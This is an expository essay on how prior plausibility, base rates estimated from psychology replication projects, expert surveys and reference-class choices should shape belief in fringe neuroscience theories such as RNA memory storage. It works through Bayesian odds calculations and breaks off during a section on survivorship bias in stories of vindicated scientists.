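# How Base Rates and Prior Plausibility Should Shape Belief in Fringe Neuroscience Theories

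## What a fringe theory is and how evidence changes its odds

A fringe theory is one that most scientists in the relevant field do not take seriously. Examples in neuroscience include the theories that consciousness arises from quantum processes inside neurons and that the brain stores memories in RNA, the molecule that carries copies of genetic instructions around the cell. Occasionally a laboratory publishes an experiment that appears to support a fringe theory. A reader deciding how much to believe the theory should consider both the new evidence and the reasons the field already had for rejecting it.

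Bayes' rule combines the earlier reasons for believing or doubting a theory with a new result. It needs two inputs: how probable the theory was before the experiment, and how much more probable the result is if the theory is true than if it is false. Fringe results are difficult to judge largely because it is hard to keep these inputs separate.

### What makes a theory fringe

In ordinary use "fringe" is close to an insult, and many scholars build a verdict into the word. Gradowski (2024), in *Fringe Theories*, a philosophical analysis of the term, describes a fringe-negative camp, for whom such theories are backward and uninformed, and a fringe-positive camp, for whom they are pioneering. Either definition settles in advance what the evidence ought to settle. Gradowski offers three measures that leave truth out of it:

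- **Sociological:** how far the theory is absent from the journals and other forums of its field.
- **Cognitive:** whether its proponents put anomalies in the foreground, or reinterpret known data through unconventional concepts.
- **Normative:** how many scientific norms the theory defies. Gradowski lists seven: evidence that the discipline accepts, consistency with established theories and facts, a known or at least possible mechanism, internal coherence, parsimony, controlled experiments, and a proposer with relevant training.

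All of these come in degrees, and they can conflict. In 2023 dozens of researchers signed a public letter that labelled as "pseudoscience" integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how a system integrates information. Consciousness researchers often debate the theory in print, so it is hardly fringe by the sociological measure. The signatories objected that nobody could test the theory as a whole, which is an objection about norms. Gradowski, who defends more tolerance towards fringe theories, kept the neutral account in a 2026 version of *Fringe Theories*.

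Fringe status and low probability overlap but are not the same. Conflict with well-established facts is a direct reason to think a theory improbable. The lack of any conceivable mechanism is also a direct reason, though a weaker one. A proposer's lack of a doctorate is much weaker evidence. Absence from journals is evidence only to the extent that editors and reviewers had good reasons for not being interested.

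### Bayes' rule in odds form

The probability of a hypothesis before anyone counts the new evidence is its prior probability, or prior. Its probability afterwards is the posterior. The arithmetic is simplest in odds, which are the probability that the hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false: a horse with odds of 7 to 5 has a 7/12 chance of winning. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence. It is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Bayes' rule connects them:

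posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The rule follows from Bayes' theorem, which gives the probability of a hypothesis H after evidence E as P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E). The theorem also applies to the claim that H is false. Dividing one equation by the other cancels P(E), the overall probability of the evidence. This helps because P(E) is usually the hardest term to evaluate, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*.

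Suppose an experiment produces a result that would occur half the time if a theory were true and one time in twenty if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 0.5 / 0.05, or 10. A reader who gave the theory a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 started with odds of 1 to 999. Multiplying those odds by 10 gives 10 to 999, a probability of about 1 in 100. A reader who started at 1 in 2 had odds of 1 to 1 and now has odds of 10 to 1, a probability of 10 in 11. Both readers reasoned correctly, but the first is still confident that the theory is false and the second is nearly convinced that it is true.

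The low figure surprises many people, but counting cases makes it easier to accept. If 10,000 theories each have a prior of 1 in 1,000 and each is tested in one such experiment, about 10 are true, and 5 of those give a positive result. About 9,990 are false, and one in twenty of those, roughly 500, also give a positive result. So only 5 of the roughly 505 positive results come from true theories.

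The table shows the posterior probability for other priors and for stronger evidence.

| Prior probability | Likelihood ratio 10 | Likelihood ratio 100 | Likelihood ratio 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 53% | 92% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

Likelihood ratios from separate experiments multiply if the results are independent under each hypothesis. Three such results, each with a ratio of 10, would raise the 1-in-1,000 theory to about even odds. Three runs that share a hidden flaw are not independent, so they would not raise the odds that far.

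### Where the prior enters

Both readers in the example accept the same likelihood ratio. The sceptic's low prior lowers the posterior but does not change the strength of the evidence. This holds whenever the competing hypotheses are fully specified, meaning that each assigns the result a definite probability. For example, five heads in a row have a probability of 1/32 with a fair coin and 1 with a two-headed coin, so the ratio is 32 to 1 in favour of the two-headed coin, whatever anyone believed beforehand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) states the general point that once both likelihoods are fixed, the prior does not affect the factor by which the evidence multiplies the odds.

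Some statisticians go further and want to keep priors out of scientific discussions of evidence altogether. The biostatistician Richard Royall, discussed in the same entry, argues that likelihoods are better known and more objective than priors, which are "generally unknown and/or personal". On this view, researchers should report how strongly the data favour one hypothesis over another, and readers can apply their own priors. That division of labour is sensible for coins. It also shows that critics who accept the likelihoods make a common mistake when they dismiss a favourable result as no evidence at all because the theory is absurd. They can only say that the evidence is not enough.

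Theories of the brain, however, rarely face a rival as definite as a fair coin. "The theory is false" usually covers many explanations, each of which gives the result a different probability. *Bayes’ Law is About Multiple Hypothesis Testing*, an online forum post, points out that the notation "not H" hides this variety. To find the probability of the result if the theory is false, one has to average the probabilities under the rival explanations, weighting each by that explanation's relative plausibility. Prior judgements therefore affect the likelihood ratio as well as the prior odds.

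A rival explanation can weaken the evidence for a theory. In a hypothetical experiment, a laboratory injects untrained animals with RNA from trained ones, and the recipients respond as if they had been trained. Suppose this outcome has a probability of 0.5 if RNA carries the memory and 0.05 if the injection does nothing. If these are the only two possibilities, the likelihood ratio is 10. But RNA from trained animals might merely make the recipients jumpier, and the outcome might then also have a probability of 0.5. If a reader thinks this explanation has a one-in-three chance of being right when the memory theory is false, the probability of the outcome under a false memory theory is (2/3 × 0.05) + (1/3 × 0.5) = 0.2. The likelihood ratio drops to 2.5, so a prior of 1 in 1,000 rises to about 1 in 400 instead of about 1 in 100.

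The ratio dropped because of how plausible one rival was relative to the other, not because of the reader's opinion of the memory theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on inductive logic includes relative plausibility in its version of the odds rule, in which the odds against a theory are a sum over its rivals. Each rival contributes its likelihood ratio against the theory, multiplied by its initial plausibility relative to the theory's. A rival that predicts the result well and was never very implausible can make up most of the sum. Experimental error and deception are often rivals of this kind.

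We also can't be sure we have listed all the rivals. The probability of a result given "none of the explanations anyone has thought of" can almost never be calculated, and statisticians have long disagreed about how to handle this catch-all. In an exchange reproduced in *G.A. Barnard* (2015), Dennis Lindley was content to reserve some small probability, ε, for hypotheses nobody had yet proposed, and to do the calculation within the remainder. George Barnard replied that ε "may be anything up to 1", so the final probabilities depend on a number nobody knows. The encyclopedia more modestly treats a posterior calculated over the known rivals as a ceiling, because an unlisted rival can only lower it. Strong enough evidence for a known rival can therefore keep a theory's probability low whatever other rivals exist, but ruling out every known rival does not establish the theory, since the true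 explanation may be one that nobody has formulated.

### Extraordinary claims

The best-known statement about fringe results is the astronomer Carl Sagan's maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?* (Deming, 2016) traces the maxim's popularity to Sagan's 1979 book *Broca's Brain* and finds older versions in the writings of the sociologist Marcello Truzzi, Laplace, and David Hume, whose version is in his essay on miracles. Sagan never defined "extraordinary", and Deming complains that people use the maxim to dismiss anything that goes against majority opinion.

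Bayes' rule gives the maxim a definite meaning. An extraordinary claim is one with a very low prior, and extraordinary evidence is evidence with a likelihood ratio large enough to make up for it. A theory that starts at 1 in 1,000 needs a ratio of 999 to reach even odds and 9,990 to reach odds of 10 to 1 in favour. Physicists reason this way even though their formal statistics usually leave priors out. *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma* (2013), a paper on standards of discovery in particle physics, gives the example of an experiment that seems to show proton collisions violating the conservation of energy. Physicists would want extremely strong evidence before accepting that, because their prior belief in it is so low. A fringe theory's prior should still be above zero, because no experiment could raise a prior of exactly zero. *Deconstructing Alien Hunting* (2023) describes the equivalent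 case, in which the prior odds for one hypothesis are infinite and no finite amount of contrary data can overturn them.

Deming prefers a stricter definition, taken from Hume, in which a claim is extraordinary only if a mass of observations contradicts it exactly. On this view, if a million people have seen lead fall when released, it takes a million and one reports of floating lead to establish the contrary. Deming fairly warns that novelty alone does not make a claim extraordinary, but his counting rule is hard to defend. Under Bayes' rule, the weight of an observation depends on how well it discriminates between hypotheses, so one carefully controlled demonstration can outweigh a great many casual reports. The demand for an exact match is also a problem. Deming argues that if a cold fusion experiment differs from the failed ones in even one parameter, the earlier failures no longer count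 against it. But what physicists know about similar apparatus surely bears on the new device to some degree.

A weakness of the Bayesian reading is that it moves the argument to the prior without settling it. Wright (2021), in *Strategies and Advice for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, accepts that the maxim is essentially a paraphrase of Bayes's theorem, but urges caution in applying it to astronomers who argue that their colleagues are too quick to rule out alien technology as an explanation for odd objects. Wright says one should first check whether these astronomers are claiming that the prior is too small or that the posterior is close to one. Wright once thought it very improbable that an earlier technological species had lived on Earth, assuming it would have left obvious traces. Later work showed that the traces might well not be obvious, so Wright raised that prior,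 though it is still low.

People can easily fall into the same confusion with theories of the brain. Suppose neuroscientists give a theory a probability of 1 in 1,000,000, and a critic persuades them that 1 in 1,000 is fairer. A result with a likelihood ratio of 10 then raises the probability to about 1 in 100, instead of 1 in 100,000. The critic's correction makes the posterior about a thousand times higher, but the theory is still very probably false.

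### Novella's case for weighing plausibility

Some people object to using priors at all. The neurologist Steven Novella replies to them in *In Defense of Prior Probability* (2015), a blog post that answers a reader's letter. The reader worried that judgements of plausibility rest on gut feeling, and that a sceptic could always demand stronger evidence than whatever was offered.

For Novella, prior plausibility is what existing evidence already tells us about a question. If your spouse comes home with a dented fender that has blood and brown hair on it, and says the car hit a deer, you will probably believe it. If your spouse says the car hit a Bigfoot, you will want more evidence, even though the fender is the same. Under the odds rule, the dent and the hair are about as probable on either story, so the likelihood ratio between them is close to 1 and the difference in belief comes from the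 priors. Novella adds that the evidence needed to overturn a conclusion should be proportional to the evidence that established it. Judging each new result as if nothing were known beforehand would favour it merely for being recent. An earlier post, *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence* (2007), reduces Sagan's maxim to the premises "that we know stuff and that not all evidence is created equal".

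Novella concedes that weighing plausibility will lead scientists to reject some true hypotheses. He argues that, with a given set of data, any rule that accepts fewer false claims will also miss more true ones, and that a rule that ignores plausibility accepts a great many false claims. He calls this trade-off zero-sum, but that understates his case because the numbers of false claims avoided and true claims missed are rarely equal. Believing every positive result among the 10,000 imaginary theories above would mean accepting about 500 false theories to gain 5 true ones.

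As for gut feeling, Novella agrees that plausibility is a judgement, but says science needs judgement anyway. Scientists also have to judge how rigorous a study is and whether its flaws are fatal. He thinks the judgement is easy at the extremes. Few people would ask for the same evidence for a slightly better lithium battery as for a sealed box that supposedly produces free energy, since only the box would overturn the laws of thermodynamics. Between the extremes the judgement is less clear, and he relies on the scientific community, hoping that individual biases average out when many people weigh in.

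That hope is the weakest part of the argument, because averaging removes the biases that differ from person to person but not the ones a whole field shares, and a theory becomes fringe because a field shares a low opinion of it. Novella tells anyone who feels unfairly treated to produce better evidence, since high-quality evidence "trumps everything else". That is true in principle for any prior above zero, but someone first has to think the theory is worth the cost of the experiment.

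## Estimating a prior from base rates

The most direct way to get a prior for a fringe theory would be to look up how often earlier ones turned out to be true. The share of a class of hypotheses that turn out to be true is called the base rate, and the class is called the reference class. If historians had listed 1,000 fringe theories of the brain and found that 10 were right, a new theory could start with a prior of 1 in 100 if we knew nothing else about it.

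Nobody seems to have listed the fringe theories in neuroscience, or in science as a whole, and recorded which ones succeeded. The successes alone would be easier to count, although stories of vindicated scientists are a poor guide even to those. The total number of fringe theories would be harder to establish, because they are often absent from their field's journals and leave few records. A historian would also have to decide what counts as one theory. The idea that RNA stores memories could be a single entry, or there could be one for each type of RNA proposed. Theories that are still undecided or turned out to be half right would be hard to classify as successes or failures.

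These choices can greatly change the base rate. A historian who was sure of 5 vindications would get 10% from a list of 50 theories and 0.1% from a list of 5,000. Without a full count of fringe theories, one has to start from hypotheses whose outcomes have been counted, or from expert opinion, and then adjust for what the theory claims.

### Prediction markets on psychology experiments

The best-measured base rates come from psychology. Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015), in *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, inferred priors from researchers' bets. The bets were on 44 studies, published in three leading psychology journals, that other teams were about to repeat for the Reproducibility Project: Psychology. Psychologists, from graduate students to professors, each received $100 to trade contracts on the outcomes. A contract paid $1 if the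 replication found a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original, and nothing otherwise. A price of 60 cents therefore corresponds to roughly a 60% chance of replication.

That price is not yet the probability that the hypothesis is true. A replication can miss a real effect, and it can also succeed by luck when there is no effect. If p₁ is the probability of the hypothesis after the original study, then in simplified form:

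price = p₁ × (chance of detecting a real effect) + (1 − p₁) × (chance of a false positive)

Dreber and colleagues estimated both chances from each replication's design and solved for p₁. They then removed the original study's contribution in the same way to get the prior.

| Stage | Median probability that the hypothesis is true | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Before the original study | 8.8% | 0.7% to 66% |
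| After the original positive result | 56% | 10% to 97% |
| After a successful replication | 98% | 93% to 99% |
| After a failed replication | 6.3% | under 1% to 80% |

In odds form, going from 8.8% to 56% takes a likelihood ratio of about 13, and going from 56% to 98% takes one of nearly 40. The 56% is an estimate of the positive predictive value, the share of statistically significant findings that reflect real effects, so a typical positive finding in these journals was only slightly more likely to be true than false.

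The market prices were informative but perhaps too high. They correctly predicted the results of 29 of the 41 completed replications, but the average price was 55% and only 39% of the replications succeeded. A formal test did not rule out that the prices were accurate probabilities. If traders were too optimistic, however, the true priors were lower than 8.8%. Dreber and colleagues also suggest that top journals may favour surprising findings, in which case the average hypothesis in psychology has a higher prior than the ones they studied.

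In a blog post with the same title as the paper, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2015) objected to calling such hypotheses "true" or "false", and said that the probability of being true generally has no real meaning. His objection is reasonable for many psychological effects, which may be tiny or appear in only some groups of people. It matters less for a claim like "RNA carries the content of memories", which is closer to a yes-or-no question, although RNA might still play some small part.

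### Priors inferred from replication rates

One can also estimate a prior from replication results. The Reproducibility Project repeated 100 studies, and only 36% of the original positive findings replicated. *Estimating statistical power, posterior probability and publication bias of psychological research* (Ingre and Nilsonne, 2018) works out which priors would fit that rate.

Suppose psychologists test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, and their studies detect 60% of real effects. They get 60 true positives, plus 45 false positives because 5% of the 900 false hypotheses pass the usual significance threshold. So 57% of the positive findings are real, and if other teams repeat them with equally sensitive studies, about 35% will replicate, close to the observed rate. Ingre and Nilsonne used a more elaborate version that lets sensitivity vary between studies, and judged the plausible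 range for the prior to be 5% to 20%. If the prior were below about 2.5%, the original studies would have needed a sensitivity above 100% to produce the replications that succeeded.

However, very different priors can produce the same replication rate. If 500 of the 1,000 hypotheses are true and studies detect only 40% of real effects, the studies produce 200 true positives and 25 false ones. About 89% of the positive findings are real, but only about 36% replicate, because the repeat studies also miss most of the real effects.

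Wilson and Wixted (2023), in *On the Importance of Modeling the Invisible World of Underlying Effect Sizes*, defend a similar view. They assume that half of tested hypotheses are true and that studies have a 50% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Their model predicts that 91% of significant findings are real but that only 58% would replicate. If small differences in procedure weaken the effects in the repeat experiments, the predicted replication rate falls to 45%. They attribute the remaining gap with the observed rate to questionable research practices, imperfect replications or both. They say that the true base rate is "not knowable" and that they chose even odds to avoid committing themselves. Their model shows that a high base rate is compatible with the replication results, but it provides no evidence that the base rate is high.

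Other assumptions give much lower figures. If we treat unpublished negative tests as missing data, the same replication project implies that researchers ran about 700 tests to produce 73 of its studies, and that the effect was negligible in roughly 93% of those tests. The base rate would then be about 7%. However, the 700 tests include alternative analyses of the same experiment, so this is not quite a count of hypotheses.

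Priors also differ between neighbouring fields. *The Prior Odds of Testing a True Effect* (2018), an earlier paper by Wilson and Wixted, found lower prior odds in social psychology than in cognitive psychology. It based its estimates on how often replications reversed the direction of the original result. When there is no real effect, this should happen half the time by chance. About 25% of the social psychology replications reversed direction, which suggests that about half of the original findings were false positives. If the original studies detected half of real effects at the 5% threshold, each positive result had a likelihood ratio of 10, and the prior odds must have been about 1 to 10, a probability of 9%.

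*Wilson and Wixted's False False-Positive Rates*, a 2026 blog post, points out a serious flaw in the method. The method relies on the assumption that real effects never change direction in a replication, but small effects in insensitive studies often do. Studies with about a 10% chance of detecting their effects could produce the same 25% reversal rate even if every effect were real.

A base rate of about 10% is therefore a reasonable central figure for hypotheses that psychologists test and publish. Anything from 5% to 50% could fit the replication data, depending on how sensitive we assume the original studies were.

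### Replication in biology and neuroscience

No comparable set of priors exists for neuroscience, but several recent projects have measured how often results replicate in nearby fields. Among the closest is the Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative, which its coordinators describe in eLife's *Reproducibility*. The team drew experiments from a random sample of Brazilian life-science articles and chose three methods, including the elevated plus maze, a test of anxiety in rodents. They planned for three laboratories to repeat each of 60 experiments without knowing the original results, but ended up with 97 valid replications of 47 experiments.

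In the team's preprint, the success rate depended heavily on the definition of success:

- 45% of the original effects fell within the range that the replications predicted.
- 40% of experiments had at least half of their replications judged successful by the laboratories that ran them.
- 26% of the combined replication estimates fell within the original study's margin of error.
- 19% of the combined estimates were statistically significant in the original direction.
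- 15% of experiments had at least half of their replications reach significance individually.

None of these is a base rate of true hypotheses. The coordinators found large differences between laboratories even though nobody had an incentive to get a particular answer, and they suspect that technical difficulty explains part of the low rate. Almost a third of the replications were invalid because of protocol deviations, poor documentation or similar problems.

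Recordings from living brains have the same problem. For *Reproducibility of in vivo electrophysiological measurements in mice* (2025), ten laboratories aimed the same type of electrode at the same brain location in mice performing the same decision task. Some outcomes still varied a great deal across 121 recordings, partly because the electrodes did not always reach the intended spot. Failing to replicate a neuroscience finding is therefore weaker evidence against a hypothesis than failing to replicate a simple questionnaire study. The original findings may also be less secure, since Szucs and Ioannidis estimated in *Empirical assessment of published effect sizes and power* (2017) that cognitive neuroscience studies had even less statistical power than psychology studies.

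*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports the largest recent replication project, which tested 274 positive claims from 164 papers in 54 journals. About 55% of the claims replicated, as did 49% of the papers after weighting for those with several claims. Replication rates ranged from 29% to 75% across thirteen measures of success. The typical effect was a correlation of 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. *Estimating the Replicability of Sports and Exercise Science Research* (2025) found that 28% of studies replicated.

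These success rates are all for hypotheses that already had a positive result, so the priors before that result were probably lower. The psychology calculations show that a 50% replication rate is compatible with a prior near 10% if the original studies were sensitive.

### Why a fringe theory usually starts lower

A researcher had already judged each hypothesis in these projects worth the time, and reviewers had found it interesting and not absurd. A fringe theory has, by definition, failed to persuade most researchers and reviewers. If their judgement is even slightly better than chance, the theories they reject should be true less often than the ones they test.

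A fringe theory also usually claims more than a typical psychology hypothesis. The typical hypothesis is that one group will score higher than another, which can be true even if the researcher's explanation for the difference is wrong. A theory that RNA stores memories requires both that the experimental effect is real and that the proposed explanation is correct. If a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that RNA from trained animals changes the behaviour of untrained ones, and a 5% chance that such a change would be due to memory transfer, the probability that this procedure transfers memories is 0.5%.

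A field can neglect a theory because the experiments are expensive or because the topic falls between two disciplines. Such neglect is weak evidence that the theory is false, and if the theory makes a modest claim that fits known biology, 5% or 10% might be a fair starting prior. The low prior for most fringe theories should come from the reasons they were rejected. Unpopularity alone does not justify a prior of one in a million.

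### Asking experts

Instead of counting past cases, one could ask specialists how probable they think a theory is. Memory research is a good place to try this. In recent years, researchers have used light to switch on engrams, the groups of neurons thought to hold particular memories, and some now say there is a consensus that ensembles of synaptic connections store memories. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed neuroscientists in *What are memories made of?* because it was unclear how far the field agreed.

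The level of agreement in a survey like this does not directly give a prior for a rival theory. Suppose 5% of respondents reject the synaptic account. They might favour several different alternatives, so the share who believe in RNA storage could be far smaller. The other 95% might each give RNA storage a 2% chance of being right, or no chance at all. A question about which theory people accept cannot distinguish these cases, so a survey meant to supply priors should ask for a probability for each theory. It should also word the theories carefully, because someone can believe both that synapses hold most of a memory and that RNA helps to maintain it.

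Experts may also be poor forecasters, individually or on average. Before the markets opened, Dreber and colleagues asked participants how likely each study was to replicate. The average of their answers predicted the correct outcome for 58% of the studies, which was not reliably better than chance. Giving more weight to participants who rated their own expertise highly lowered the figure to 50%. The markets did better, at 71%, perhaps because traders could learn from prices and bet more when they were confident.

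A prediction market needs an outcome, however, and most fringe theories don't have a date on which someone will declare them true or false. A market could instead cover a specific experiment, such as whether an independent laboratory will reproduce a reported RNA transfer. To keep the cost down, Dreber and colleagues suggest opening markets on many studies and then replicating only a random few. A reader could use the resulting price to estimate how likely the effect is to replicate, but would still have to judge how likely the theory is if the effect does replicate.

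Expert opinion on a fringe theory is also limited by the shared bias that weakens Novella's appeal to the scientific community. A survey of neuroscientists is good evidence for an outsider who cannot assess the arguments against the theory. But a reader who has already lowered the prior because of those arguments should not lower it again by the full amount because experts find them convincing.

### Choosing a reference class

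The reference class problem is that any theory belongs to many classes, and each class can suggest a different prior. The table below illustrates this with a hypothetical theory, defended by a few researchers, that memories survive as quantum states inside neurons. The base rates are guesses, since nobody has measured them, and the last column gives the posterior after an experiment with a likelihood ratio of 10.

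| Reference class | Illustrative prior | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| A minority view among specialists | 1 in 20 | 34% |
| A fringe phenomenon | 1 in 1,000 | 1% |
| A claim that conflicts with known physics | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01% |

The theory's defenders will naturally prefer the first row, and its critics the last.

People who argue about fringe topics often disagree about the reference class without realising it. In one online dispute over whether scientists should study unidentified aerial phenomena, a sceptic wanted to dismiss them as members of the general class of fringe phenomena. When asked how that class differed from the faint effects that respectable scientists work hard to replicate, the sceptic gave three features: enthusiastic promotion by non-scientists, conflict with well-understood principles, and earlier studies that had found the claims false. The opponent replied that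 the existence of aliens would break no scientific principle, that scientists ignore some subjects because nobody funds them, and that nobody is judging a claim before investigation if it has already been studied and refuted.

If earlier failures are the reason for putting a theory in a class with a low base rate, those failures can't be counted again as evidence against it. Its other features still help set the prior before anyone runs a new test. Claims that enthusiasts promote and scientists reject are probably true less often than claims that scientists take seriously. This can be true even if scientists are sometimes wrong and their rejection has nothing to do with status.

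Another participant proposed the class of theories that keep making excuses for why they are hard to test. Somebody replied that a rolling ball slows to a stop, which would refute the theory of inertia if physicists did not have the "excuse" of friction. Friction is an auxiliary assumption, which every theory needs to connect it with what an experiment measures. Physicists can measure friction separately and predict what happens when they reduce it. Excuses that nobody can check separately are a better reason for a low prior than excuses in general.

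One participant in the dispute also mistakenly claimed that UFO sightings had more or less disappeared once everybody carried a camera, and withdrew the claim when the other side produced Canadian figures showing that reports had risen over 25 years. The rise doesn't show that any of the reports involved an alien craft, but the mistake shows that what people treat as the known record of a reference class may only be an assumption.

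There is no rule for choosing the correct class. Members of a narrow class resemble the theory more closely, but there are fewer of them, and a class with one member has no useful base rate. A sensible approach is to start with the narrowest class that has some real information, then adjust for how the theory differs from typical members of that class. For the quantum memory theory, a reader might start at about 10%, the base rate for ordinary tested hypotheses, then lower the estimate because the field rejects the theory, and lower it further if physicists have good calculations showing that the quantum states could not last. The class of theories that conflict with physics has a low base rate because the conflict was real in those cases, so the quantum memory theory belongs in that class only to the extent that the calculations are sound.

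### Adjusting for what the theory claims

The adjustment should begin with the theory's mechanism and its fit with established results. The prior should rise if biologists have already observed the proposed mechanism elsewhere, and fall if the mechanism would require a new kind of molecule or force. It should also fall if the theory leaves established results unexplained. For example, much of what neuroscientists know about memory concerns changes at synapses, so a theory that memories are stored elsewhere has to explain why those changes accompany learning.

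Neuroscientists can describe a plausible mechanism for almost any theory, which makes it easy to overrate a theory that has one. *Plausibility vs. probability, prior distributions, and the garden of forking paths*, a post on Gelman's blog, illustrates the problem with a die. Rolling 1, 4, 3 and 6 in that order is plausible, but its probability is only 1 in 1,296. The post applies this to the claim that reading words about old age makes people walk more slowly. One could just as easily argue that the words make students walk faster, or that the effect depends on their politics or whether they like old people. Each story sounds reasonable, but these large effects can't all be operating at once. The same limit applies to theories of memory. If 20 theories each name a different main storage site, their probabilities can add up to no more than 1, so the average prior is at most 1 in 20, and the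 well-supported theories will take most of the total.

#### Multiplying the links

A theory that needs several things to be true is less probable than any one of them. For RNA to transfer a memory between animals, at least four claims must hold:

1. Training changes RNA in a way that is specific to what the animal learned.
2. Those changes carry the content of the memory.
3. The RNA survives extraction and injection and reaches suitable cells in the recipient.
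4. The recipient's cells use it to recreate the memory.

If the claims are independent and each has a probability of 0.2, the probability that all four are true is 0.2⁴ = 0.0016, or 1 in 625. Most people would guess a much higher number from the list, because no single claim seems hopeless.

The calculation is easy to misuse. Claims like these are seldom independent. If training writes specific information into RNA, it becomes more likely that cells have some way of reading it. Each claim should therefore be given its probability assuming the earlier claims are true. With 0.2 for the first claim and 0.5 for each of the others, the product is 0.025, or 1 in 40, more than 15 times higher. A critic can also make any theory look hopeless by dividing it into enough claims and giving each a modest probability. One check is to ask whether the theory could still be true if one of the claims were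 false. For example, RNA might store memories within an animal even if nobody can transfer them. Another is to divide the accepted theory in the same way and see whether it also comes out absurdly improbable.

#### A prior built in the open

Dawid and Wells (2024) set out such judgements for supersymmetry, the hypothesis in physics that every known particle, whether a fermion or a boson, has a partner of the other type. Many physicists expected the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva to find these partners, but it did not. In *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry*, Dawid and Wells tried to work out how much belief in the theory was reasonable before and after those searches.

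They first separated supersymmetry in general from the version in which the partners are light enough that colliders might produce them. They also asked whether the theory is viable, meaning that it agrees with all the data one could collect in a given domain, rather than the harder question of whether it is true. Then they listed seven arguments for it. Some are aesthetic, one comes from string theory, and four are observations that would be more probable if the theory were right, such as the way the strengths of three forces converge at high energies. The aesthetic and string-theory arguments support supersymmetry in general and only indirectly support the version that colliders could test. Similarly, an argument for a broad idea in neuroscience, such as that molecules inside cells help to maintain memories, only indirectly supports a specific claim about RNA.

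To keep the priors from being arbitrary, Dawid and Wells followed two guidelines. Priors for new theories should reflect how often theories in the field have made successful predictions, and priors should not differ greatly without a reason. They ran the calculation for people who are optimistic or pessimistic about theory building. The optimists' belief fell moderately after the collider results but stayed substantial, while the pessimists' belief started lower and hardly changed.

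Some physicists will think these conclusions are too favorable to the theory. The first guideline treats a field's past success as evidence for its new theories, and a critic can reply that particle physics succeeded under different conditions, when experiments could quickly correct mistakes. But the critic can see exactly which assumption to dispute. The same guideline would usually count against fringe theories in neuroscience, because few of them come from a research tradition with a record of successful predictions.

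### Reporting a range and carrying it through

A single figure for the prior is misleading because estimating it involves so many judgement calls. It is better to choose a low, a middle and a high value, give the reason for each, and run the calculation with all three. For RNA transfer, the high value could be the 1 in 40 from the linked claims and the middle value the 1 in 625 from the independent ones. A reader who thinks the theory clashes badly with what is known about synapses might choose 1 in 10,000 as the low value.

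The likelihood ratio needs a range too. In the hypothetical injection experiment, it was 10, or 2.5 once the reader allowed for jumpier recipients.

| Prior | Posterior with likelihood ratio 2.5 | Posterior with likelihood ratio 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.025% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 625 | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| 1 in 40 | 6% | 20% |

The posteriors range from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 5. All are below one half, so people who disagree about the prior can still agree after this experiment that the theory is probably false, though they may well disagree about whether to fund another experiment.

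Someone who needs a single number to act on can take a weighted average of the priors. If the three values have equal weight, the average is about 0.0089, or 1 in 112. The highest value, 1 in 40, accounts for nearly all of it. Replacing 1 in 10,000 with 1 in a million would barely change the average, whereas removing 1 in 40 would make it about ten times smaller. It is therefore most useful to debate whether the highest value deserves its weight.

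A reader who is unsure which of the three priors is right has to average them before updating on the evidence. If a much better experiment had a likelihood ratio of 1,000, the three priors would give posteriors of 9%, 62% and 96%, which average 56%. Updating the average prior instead gives 90%, which is the correct answer. A result that the theory predicted far better than its rivals is also evidence for the view on which the theory was more likely to begin with, so the weight given to each prior should shift towards the highest one.

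Authors who prefer not to publish a prior can report the break-even point, the prior at which their result would bring the theory to even odds. For a likelihood ratio of L, it is 1 / (L + 1). A ratio of 10 gives 1 in 11, and a ratio of 2.5 gives 2 in 7. Readers whose own prior is below the break-even point should still think the theory is more likely false than true.

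## Survivorship bias in stories of vindicated scientists

Defenders of a fringe theory often answer a low prior by arguing that experts laughed at Galileo too, and he was right. The Respectful Insolence blog post *The Galileo Gambit 2017* (2017) calls this argument the Galileo gambit and notes that people have used it to defend alternative medicine, intelligent design and psychic abilities. Meyers (2023), in *Prophets Without Honor*, moves from Galileo and Alfred Wegener, who proposed that the continents drift, to J. Thomas Looney, who argued that the Earl of Oxford wrote Shakespeare's plays.

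Being laughed at doesn't make a theory true, but a better version of the argument is about how much weight a field's opinion deserves. A fringe theory gets a low prior partly because specialists reject it. If specialists have often rejected true theories, their rejection is weaker evidence than it seems, and the prior should be higher.

### The argument from history

Gradowski argues this by induction from theories that scientists once derided and now accept. For centuries astronomers dismissed reports of rocks falling from the sky as impossible and "vulgar". Mariners reported 235 sightings of glowing seas between 1915 and 1993, and experts routinely attributed them to hallucination until researchers found the glow in old satellite images in 2005. Fifteen journals rejected Lynn Margulis's paper arguing that parts of complex cells descend from bacteria. Cell specialists insisted for more than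 half a century that the Golgi body, now recognised as a standard part of the cell, was an artefact of bad staining.

The standard example is continental drift. Wegener, a meteorologist with a degree in astronomy, proposed the theory in the early 1910s. Others had suggested something similar since 1596, mostly because the coasts on either side of the Atlantic fit together. Geologists ridiculed the idea for half a century. Few people published on it between 1930 and 1960, and *Nature* carried no articles about it before 1960. Opinion changed around 1967, when new evidence confirmed that the seafloor spreads and plate tectonics offered a possible mechanism for moving continents. Gradowski argues that the delay also held back practical work, such as predicting earthquakes and volcanic activity.

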